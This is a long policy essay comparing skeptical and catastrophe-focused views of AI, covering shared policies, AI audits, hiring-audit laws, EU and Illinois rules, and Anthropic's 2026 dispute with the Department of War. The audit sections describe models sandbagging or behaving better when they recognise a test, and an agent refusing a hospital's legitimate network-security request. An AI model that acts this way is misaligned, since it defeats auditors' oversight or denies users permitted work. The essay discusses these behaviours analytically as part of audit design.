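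Several of the forecasts refer to "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly be a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and automating one part of AI research will only shift the bottleneck to another part. The *AI 2027* authors added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier.

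All of them also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because they expect the need for real-world feedback to slow it down.

The third forecast was that AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028 on all those that leading companies cited for their 2025 models. The fourth was that AI might nevertheless keep failing at ordinary tasks. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029, and they thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of that year. Fifth, they all thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

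Events in 2026 contradicted parts of the first and fourth forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large software jobs if someone could check the results cheaply. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast of a tool that can't work alone for long. The forecast about discovery failed first in mathematics, where AI "now regularly makes impressive breakthroughs", according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, released in August 2026. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, so this is weaker evidence about sciences that depend on slow experiments.

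The forecast that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029 hasn't been proven wrong, but one side has almost withdrawn it. When they signed the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, later than their estimates when they published their scenario, and they agreed to the 2029 forecast "only barely". By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

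A larger revision came in November, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. That milestone is narrower than strong AGI, but *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of the research. The doubling may also count against the shared view that automating parts of research would not speed it up dramatically, depending on whether a doubling is dramatic.

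The points about benchmarks and the importance of AI don't raise a similar problem. The flight to Paris doesn't either, because the authors said only that continued failure wouldn't surprise them. Their agreement on dates was always fragile, because they reached it when the *AI 2027* authors had become unusually cautious.

The policy points have held up better, because most of them don't depend on a date. The authors agreed that:

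- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, outside auditors should examine models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.
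- Governments should employ people who can follow and evaluate AI.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret burst of rapid AI improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

A skeptic can accept the rule about critical systems because current AI makes mistakes, and someone concerned about catastrophe can accept it because AI may have the wrong goals. But they may stop supporting it at different times. *AI 2027* is open to handing important decisions to AI after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under control. It also expects solving alignment to become essential for strong AGI because other controls will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep working.

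Support for spreading AI through the economy depends most on the forecasts. If AI stays a normal tool for many years, wide use brings benefits and lets people learn about its faults. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, there is much less time to learn. This weakens one reason for spreading AI but doesn't make its spread harmful, because defenders could still use it against cyberattacks. The forecast in *AI 2027* makes the warning about secret progress more urgent, but the warning also makes sense to Narayanan and Kapoor, who support openness even if AI never improves itself rapidly.

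Faster progress affects whether these policies are enough more than whether they are good. A government can spend several years hiring experts if it has until the 2030s, but not if it has only until next year. By August 2026, the *AI 2027* group had gone further than these policies and published its own proposal for pacing AI development in the United States, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

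### Other lists of shared policies

Researchers had proposed much of this list before. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) addressed "doomers" and "ethicists", roughly people worried about catastrophe and the AI ethics community. They argued that the feud between these groups helped technology lobbyists, and looked for policies that would satisfy each group on its own terms. Besides the measures in the table below, they wanted independent audits, clear liability for harm, and better science for measuring AI systems, since companies could choose whichever test results made them look good.

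Fist and colleagues started from a narrower problem. Employees of AI companies had asked governments to prepare to "pace" advanced AI, and Fist and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its costs. They therefore looked for preparations that would meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
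- They cost little, or clearly help, even if AI never automates AI research and brings the feared dangers.
- They don't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion is close to robustness, but it protects only against the mistake of preparing for a danger that never comes. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of robustness also covers policies that assume AI is a normal technology and do damage if it isn't.

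"AI as Normal Technology" sorts policies for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, into four classes. The first strengthens society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fairer labor markets. The second builds the capacity for later action through research, transparency and expertise in government. The third includes direct protections such as early warning systems and reporting requirements. The paper calls these first three classes "no regret" policies. The fourth, which includes promoting competition and open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

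Four measures recur across the lists, though the details differ.

| Measure | Arnold and Toner (2024) | Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Joint statement (2025) | Fist and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff in government | Better pay, funding and faster hiring | More technical expertise | Staff who can track and evaluate AI | At least $84 million a year for the federal AI center, CAISI |
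| Incident reporting | A public system with powers to investigate | Required reports of adverse events | Rapid public release of information on safety incidents | A legal duty that also covers models used only inside a company |
| Disclosure by developers | Training data, test results and risk management | Transparency for high-stakes systems | Safety measures and the case for a system's safety | Risk management and the rules models are trained to follow |
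| Whistleblower protection | Not on the list | Included | Included | New federal legislation |

Hiring expert government staff is the clearest example of a policy that both skeptics about AI capabilities and people worried about catastrophe can support. A government that can't judge whether a hospital's AI tool works probably can't judge whether a model is dangerous either, though the two jobs need partly different specialists. Both groups can also support whistleblower protection, since an employee may know that a product is faulty or that a company has hidden a dangerous test result. A law that protected only reports of catastrophic risk would not address the skeptics' concern about faulty products.

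Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe can also both support incident reporting but want different incidents reported. A skeptic wants reports of failures such as a diagnostic tool missing hundreds of patients. Fist and colleagues support the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require reports about, among other things, an unreleased model that showed it could greatly speed up AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong. A system designed around such reports might never record the diagnostic tool's failures. One system can serve both groups if the law lists both kinds of event and sends each report to someone who can act on it.

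Some policies are low-regret only for people who share a further belief. Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly to extend the American lead and leave more time to manage risks. Narayanan and Kapoor classed export controls as nonproliferation, which they reject as a general strategy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they called the existing controls a modest step on which reasonable people could disagree, but doubted that such controls could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than a few months. Whether the controls would be worthwhile if AI turned out to be normal depends largely on how much one values an American lead over China, which does not follow from either worry about AI.

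### Objections to building on common ground

Most policies on these lists, such as reporting, disclosure and expert staff, help a government learn about a danger but don't stop a company from creating it. People who think the dangerous world is likely can fairly complain that seeking agreement leaves out what they want most. In the invented table, someone who gives that world a 60 percent chance values reporting alone at 2.6 and reporting with the ban at 4.6. Adopting only reporting gives up more than two fifths of the benefit this person expects from having both.

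The joint statement contains at least one strong measure. Taken literally, its rule against autonomous AI control of technology companies could prevent a company from handing its research over to AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to do, according to the statement. But the rule is strong partly because it is short, and it doesn't define how much human involvement would be enough.

Mild policies can also be hard to pass. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which they blamed on the number of people in government who can block a decision. Resilience requires funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can impose some restrictions on AI companies. If they are right, a shared list of policies has a practical disadvantage that more agreement among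 its supporters can't fix. The list also does nothing to persuade people who hold neither worry and oppose most regulation.

Another objection is that a list drawn from two worldviews may be incoherent, but a legislature can pass such a list without its members sharing a worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor describe each worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and they warn that a defense against one set of risks can worsen another. One person who believed that open models are both the best defense and the greatest danger would be confused. Sunstein points out, however, that laws commonly reflect compromises among people whose aims conflict. A reporting duty and a hiring budget can work together even if their supporters couldn't agree on a rationale for both.

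Disagreement about the facts becomes a problem when rules conflict or when an official has to interpret a vague one. Suppose a law requires reports of "serious AI incidents", and a company's unreleased model proves unexpectedly good at AI research. An official who thinks reporting exists to catch faulty products would probably ignore the case, while one who thinks it exists to detect dangerous abilities would demand a report. The legislature avoided this dispute by leaving it to the official. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people who disagree about an abstraction often move to something more specific. A reporting law can do this by listing the events that companies must report.

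Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic problem for the worked example: nobody has a sound way to estimate *p*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules and the cards. For AI catastrophe, there are no useful past cases and no precise model, and people's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the costs and benefits are also uncertain, and that sometimes it isn't even clear whether a policy helps or hurts.

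This objection barely weakens the case for incident reporting. If reporting helps in both worlds, it helps at every probability, so supporting it requires confidence only that neither value is negative. The stronger claim, that reporting is the best single choice, holds for any *p* between 8 and 67 percent. However, some real estimates fall below or above that range, and its limits come from invented values.

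The objection matters much more for policies that help in one world and harm in the other, because choosing one implies a judgment about how likely each world is, even if no one names a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, although they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Given the values in the table, that advice makes sense only if the probability of the dangerous world is below 27 percent.

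Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. That is a serious argument against a ban, and it doesn't require a probability estimate. But it only supports leaving open models alone, and promoting them needs a further argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to be ready to change course, and a government can withdraw a subsidy more easily than a model that people have already downloaded.

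## Do both worries call for the same audits?

Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe both want outsiders to audit AI systems. The skeptics' audit measures what an agent can reliably do, and the other measures the most its underlying model could do for an attacker, so an agent can pass one and fail the other.

Both sides want the auditor to be independent. Arnold and Toner called for outside auditors, as did the 2025 joint statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later set out a detailed proposal. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about loss of control, and Rishi Bommasani, who also writes with Narayanan and Kapoor, although not every co-author endorses every claim.

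### Two audits of one agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to run its computer help desk. The agent would reset passwords, install updates and restore lost files. These skills would also help someone break into a hospital's network, so both worries apply.

The table gives an audit plan for each worry. The pass marks are invented. Much of the rest follows the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

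| | Reliability audit | Dangerous-capability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The finished agent, with the hospital's instructions, tools and permissions | The underlying model, with as few safeguards as possible and the best tools the auditor can build |
| Conditions | Real staff requests, repeated and reworded, with some tools failing and the usual staff supervising | Simulated hospital networks, expert help, a large computing budget and many tries |
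| Metric | How often the agent gets a request right on all five of five runs, and how much harm its failures do | Whether any try succeeds, what it costs, and how much skill the user needs |
| Pass mark | 99 percent of routine requests right on every run, and nothing irreversible without a person's approval | No complete attack on a well-defended network, or else proof that the developer's safeguards would stop attackers |
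| Auditor's access | The live product, its logs, the staff who use it, and notice of any changes | The model's internal workings and written reasoning, details of its training, and permission to train it further |
| Timing | During a pilot project, after each major update, and through monitoring in between | Before release and before wide use inside the company, and again when new tools make the model stronger |

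The two metrics can give opposite impressions of the same runs. If a model succeeds 60 percent of the time and tries are independent, it has about a 99 percent chance of at least one success in five tries, but only about an 8 percent chance of five successes. Developers already use the first metric, at least one success, when they test for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company practices, records best-of-five results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

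The pass marks also require different amounts of evidence. To be 95 percent confident that the help-desk agent fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, an auditor would need to see about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. Those requests would also have to be a fair sample of what the staff ask. For much rarer failures, testing alone is impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that in the same way would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Engineers in such fields therefore study how each part might fail as well as testing the whole. Nobody can yet analyze a language model that thoroughly, so the hospital should rely on backups and approvals for protection against rare disasters, even if the agent passes its audit.

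A dangerous-capability auditor needs only one clear success to show that a model can carry out an attack. Even 3,000 failures, however, show only that this auditor could not get the model to do it with the tools available, and someone with better tools might succeed later.

The same behavior can fail one audit and pass the other. Suppose the hospital asks its agent to search the hospital's network for security weaknesses, and the agent refuses because the request looks like hacking. The reliability auditor would record a failure, but an auditor checking the developer's safeguards might count the refusal as evidence that they work. Verifying the user's identity could let the agent accept the request from the hospital and refuse it from a stranger, but the developer would have to build and maintain that check.

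### What a score means

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The sepsis tool's internal test lacked construct validity because it partly measured whether a physician had already spotted the illness. A single number can mislead the auditors in both kinds of audit, usually in opposite directions.

A high score may overstate how useful a system is. If auditors tested the help-desk agent only on short, clearly worded requests, its score would partly reflect how tidy the requests were. Staff who are tired, rushed or unsure what has gone wrong don't write like that. Scores may also be too low, which can hide danger. A model may fail to attack a simulated network because the software crashed, the model refused, or the auditors gave it poor tools. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* asks companies to fund engineers who can find bugs and refusals that artificially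 lower scores. Under the code, evaluators must also try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would.

Suppose the model completes 60 percent of a set of network tasks. The hospital should assume the model will do no better on the hospital's own network, which will be messier than the test, while a security agency should assume the model can do at least that well. No single figure is cautious for both, so an auditor should report the score along with the reasons it might be too high or too low.

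The errors can also go in the opposite direction. Badly written tasks, like those the Princeton team dropped, can make an agent look less reliable than it is. A simulated network with no security staff can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Auditors therefore have to examine the causes of individual failures and successes, rather than mark every reliability score down and every danger score up.

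A model that recognizes a test can make both audits too reassuring. In a dangerous-capability audit, the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a reliability audit, it might follow the rules more carefully than it would in actual use. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* counts sandbagging as a form of deception and asks companies to reduce the risk of it. Auditors can read the model's written reasoning, vary the setting, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

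A reliability auditor can also study how the agent behaves in ordinary use, where there is no test for it to recognize. The hospital's logs may therefore be better evidence than a laboratory score. This method doesn't suit audits for dangerous capabilities, because the auditor would have to wait for an attack to get the evidence.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of requiring AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The law concerns discrimination, so it doesn't directly address either worry, but it shows what can happen when a government requires audits and leaves many of the details to the companies.

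The main measurement is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require the audit to test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would tend to get ratios near 1, but skeptics wouldn't consider it reliable.

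For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. At least one used scores that a random-number generator had produced for fake applicants, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Most used data from real applicants, but the law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit with data on few or none of its own applicants.

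Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the earlier example had 100 men, 100 women and 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 advanced, it would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, since the applicants with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. On the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

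The metric for tools that score applicants also has weak construct validity. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, half the men and half the women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio, but if the top tenth are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which later became one of the most common auditors under the law, so at least one auditor knew about the weakness before the law took effect.

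*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants are supposed to receive. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if a tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can override a person's judgment, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

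Employers also had reasons not to publish audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, while a published audit with bad results could support a much more expensive discrimination case. The city could act only on complaints, and applicants seldom knew enough to complain. When Gerchick and colleagues finished their study, they knew of no enforcement action.

Even a conscientious employer might not be able to get a thorough audit. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how its software works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't settle how auditors get access to a tool, or whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The hospital would have the same trouble with its help-desk agent, since it controls how staff use the agent but not the underlying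 model.

### Audit duties in the EU and Illinois

The EU's AI Act deals with the two kinds of risk separately. Its rules for high-risk uses are close to what a skeptic would want. They cover areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and they require systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. In most of these areas, however, the supplier may assess its own system. The rules also have no track record yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed many of them in July 2026. The rules for these areas now take effect in December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by safety rules take effect in August 2028.

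According to CSET's summary, the Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* to show how they meet these duties. The code requires tests by independent evaluators as well as by the company itself. Under the code, companies should give evaluators enough time, defined as at least 20 business days for most tests, and access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

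The requirement for independent evaluators has two exceptions. A company can proceed without them if it finds no qualified ones after a search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It can also do so if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks. A misleadingly low score could therefore help exempt a model from the outside tests that would have exposed the error.

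The code is mainly about danger, but it also lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of large-scale risk. Evaluators therefore have a reason to measure reliability, at least where failures could spread widely. The code would not require anyone to check whether the agent works at a particular hospital.

Illinois went further than the EU in requiring regular outside audits of developers, but its law covers less of what auditors could test. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill.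 The yearly audits begin in 2028, so nobody knows how well they will work.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), the law's audit applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A diagnostic tool that harmed 1,000 patients in separate incidents would not count.

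The auditor's main job is to check whether a company follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The plan has to explain how the company decides that a model is too dangerous and what it does next, but the company chooses the threshold. A company with a weak threshold could apparently pass by sticking to it. The audit is still useful, because a safety promise means little if nobody checks whether the company keeps it. But it is neither of the audits in the table, because the auditor doesn't have to find out what the model can do, and nobody has to find out whether a customer can depend on it.

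### Which systems need an audit?

A skeptic would choose which systems to audit based on how people use them. The sepsis tool needed an audit because hospitals relied on it, although it was far too small to count as a frontier model. Someone worried about catastrophe would look at capability, since a model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. A law would have to consider both use and size to cover both systems.

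Training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, is easier to check than a tool's influence on a hiring decision, so a compute threshold is harder to evade than New York City's definition. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best in performance. Their definition would cover a small company with a very capable model, which Illinois's revenue threshold would exclude. However, applying it requires measuring performance first, which raises the problem of construct validity again.

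A government could use both triggers without much conflict. It could audit the few most capable models before release, and audit any system, however simple, that people use for decisions with serious consequences. The difficulty is the cost of auditing by use, because hospitals, banks and employers far outnumber frontier developers. Rules based on use would therefore need cheaper audits or a narrower list of uses.

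### Who does the auditing?

Auditors are scarce, so the EU code allows for companies that can't find any. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors behind the New York reports. Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe would compete for some of the same auditors, particularly engineers who can build good tests for AI agents. But they also need different specialists. A hospital audit requires people who understand hospital work, while a weapons-related audit requires biologists or security experts, some with permission to handle secrets. A shortage of experts for weapons-related audits is no reason to delay hospital audits.

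Independence is harder to arrange, because the company under examination usually pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, barred either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibited payment that depended on the result. It also gave auditors access to all the material they reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, although a company could restrict note-taking or make them read documents on its premises. These rules prevent crude bribery, but auditors still have a reason to please a company that could hire them again the next year.

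Brundage and colleagues want further protection, including waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and research into other ways to pay auditors. Like Arnold and Toner, they point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees companies' financial auditors. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper. This kind of oversight would address both worries, since hospitals and security agencies both need honest auditors.

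Access limits how much any auditor can promise. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out any deception by the company that would matter. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level soon for the leading companies and say the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, even a good audit leaves some room for a company to mislead its auditor. This matters more for dangerous capabilities than for product failures, because a hospital can discover for itself that its help desk doesn't work.

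### Secrecy and publication

Skeptics have good reason to want audits published in full, because a hospital choosing between two agents needs to know how often each one fails and on what kind of request. But publishing the details of a dangerous-capability audit could be harmful, since a report explaining how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat the attack. Auditors can reduce this conflict by publishing the conclusion, the conditions and the level of confidence while keeping the method confidential.

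That leaves open who should see the rest. In Illinois, developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. They may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as they safely can. The copy they send to the state is also redacted, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see full reports in some cases. Their rule is better for both worries, because a regulator that can't read the redacted passages can't tell whether a company has removed instructions for an attack or evidence of an embarrassing failure.

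### When a pass makes people too trusting

An audit can make overtrust worse if people think it covers more than it does. After New York City's law took effect, some news reports said companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law does not require. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free from any bias. As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of that audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards although it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

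Nobody measured whether these claims changed how much employers or applicants trusted the software. The risk is still plausible, particularly if a dangerous-capability audit is called something like an "AI safety audit". A hospital manager might take a pass to mean that the help-desk agent is dependable. But the auditors would have found only that its model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model's poor performance might have helped it pass.

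Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when those no longer hold. This would help with both worries, but only if the people who rely on the audit are told when a finding lapses, since an expired certificate on a company's website looks much like a current one.

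Some of this risk may be worth accepting, because without audits buyers have only the seller's word, which may produce even more misplaced trust. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will increase investment in AI and widen its use, especially in high-stakes work. A skeptic could welcome that if the audits test AI on such work. But audits that test only for catastrophic abilities could encourage hospitals to rely on agents that nobody has checked for hospital use.

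### What a combined audit would contain

Brundage and colleagues propose the audit that comes closest to serving both worries. Their auditors would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behavior includes harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal and harm from one that is unreliable. But the proposal focuses on companies that develop frontier AI, so auditors would not necessarily see how a hospital had set up its help desk or whether its staff caught mistakes.

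A fuller audit could have a shared part and two separate tests. For the shared part, auditors would work at the developer, where they would identify the exact version of the model, check its security and incident records, and find out who has the authority to stop a release. They would also examine how the company uses the model internally, since a dangerous model might first do harm there.

The dangerous-capability test would come next, before release and with the safeguards off, followed by a test of the safeguards. The hospital would then arrange a reliability test of the finished agent during a pilot. The hospital could reuse the developer's records, which would partly solve the access problem that New York employers faced. Some runs could serve both tests. If the agent tried each ordinary network task five times, auditors could publish the share of tasks it completed every time and send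 the people studying danger the share it completed at least once. The people studying danger would still need separate attack tests, because Rabanser and colleagues' reliability metrics cover everyday variation and faults, not deliberate attacks.

The audit report should give two verdicts without combining them. A hospital's help-desk agent might be "suitable for password resets with staff supervision" while its model is "capable of serious attacks without safeguards". The hospital would act on the first verdict, and the developer and the government on the second. Each verdict would include the version tested and the changes that would void the verdict, such as a new model or broader permissions. A regulator would receive the whole report, and the public everything except details that would help an attacker.

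Such an audit would cost more than either test alone, and not every system needs both. Auditors could skip the attack tests for the sepsis tool, and an unreleased frontier model is not yet in use at any hospital where they could test it. If a legislature can afford only one kind of audit at first, it has to choose which worry to address, and calling the result an "AI audit" would hide that choice.

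## Which uses should AI be kept out of?

Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe agree more about limits on how AI is used than about any other kind of rule. Both groups would keep today's AI from controlling weapons, critical infrastructure or major government decisions on its own. But they would need different evidence before lifting such a limit. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military shows how easily people can overlook one group's reason for a limit when the other group's reason is given.

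### Weapons, power grids and government decisions

Suppose a utility wants AI to run a regional electricity grid. A skeptic would worry that a brittle system might confidently do the wrong thing during a rare storm or equipment failure unlike anything in its training data. Someone worried about catastrophe might accept that the system would run the grid well, but worry that anyone who took it over could black out the region, and that the system itself could do the same if it had the wrong goals.

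The same two reasons apply to weapons and government. An autonomous weapon might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, or it might work so well that a general no longer needs soldiers who could refuse an order. An AI system that decides welfare claims might wrongly cut off thousands of families, or it might give a ruler a bureaucracy that never objects. Either reason alone supports the 2025 joint statement's rule against autonomous control of critical systems. But they don't justify banning AI from these fields altogether, since a grid operator can use AI to forecast demand and still make the decisions.

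The two groups would also restrict somewhat different systems. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child. The two note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most of these tools use simple, decades-old statistical methods. A skeptic might restrict many of them, because a wrong prediction can cause people to lose their freedom or their children. Someone worried only about catastrophe would have no reason to restrict them, because a simple formula can't seize control of anything, but would have reason to limit AI that runs an AI company's research. A skeptic might leave that AI unrestricted as long as the research was good.

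### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophic risk, but the company has worked closely with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits and could not see directly how the department used Claude.

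In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the department said publicly it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take people out of targeting decisions. The dispute was therefore largely about who would set the limits and how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance".

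Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

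Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. No other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

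Nolan reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts allowing all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic for classified work. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic. They pointed out that if only one company's contract includes a limit, the customer can go to a competitor.

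### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no proper basis for the designation. The department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She set aside the designation, Trump's ban, and the ban on contractors dealing with the company. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

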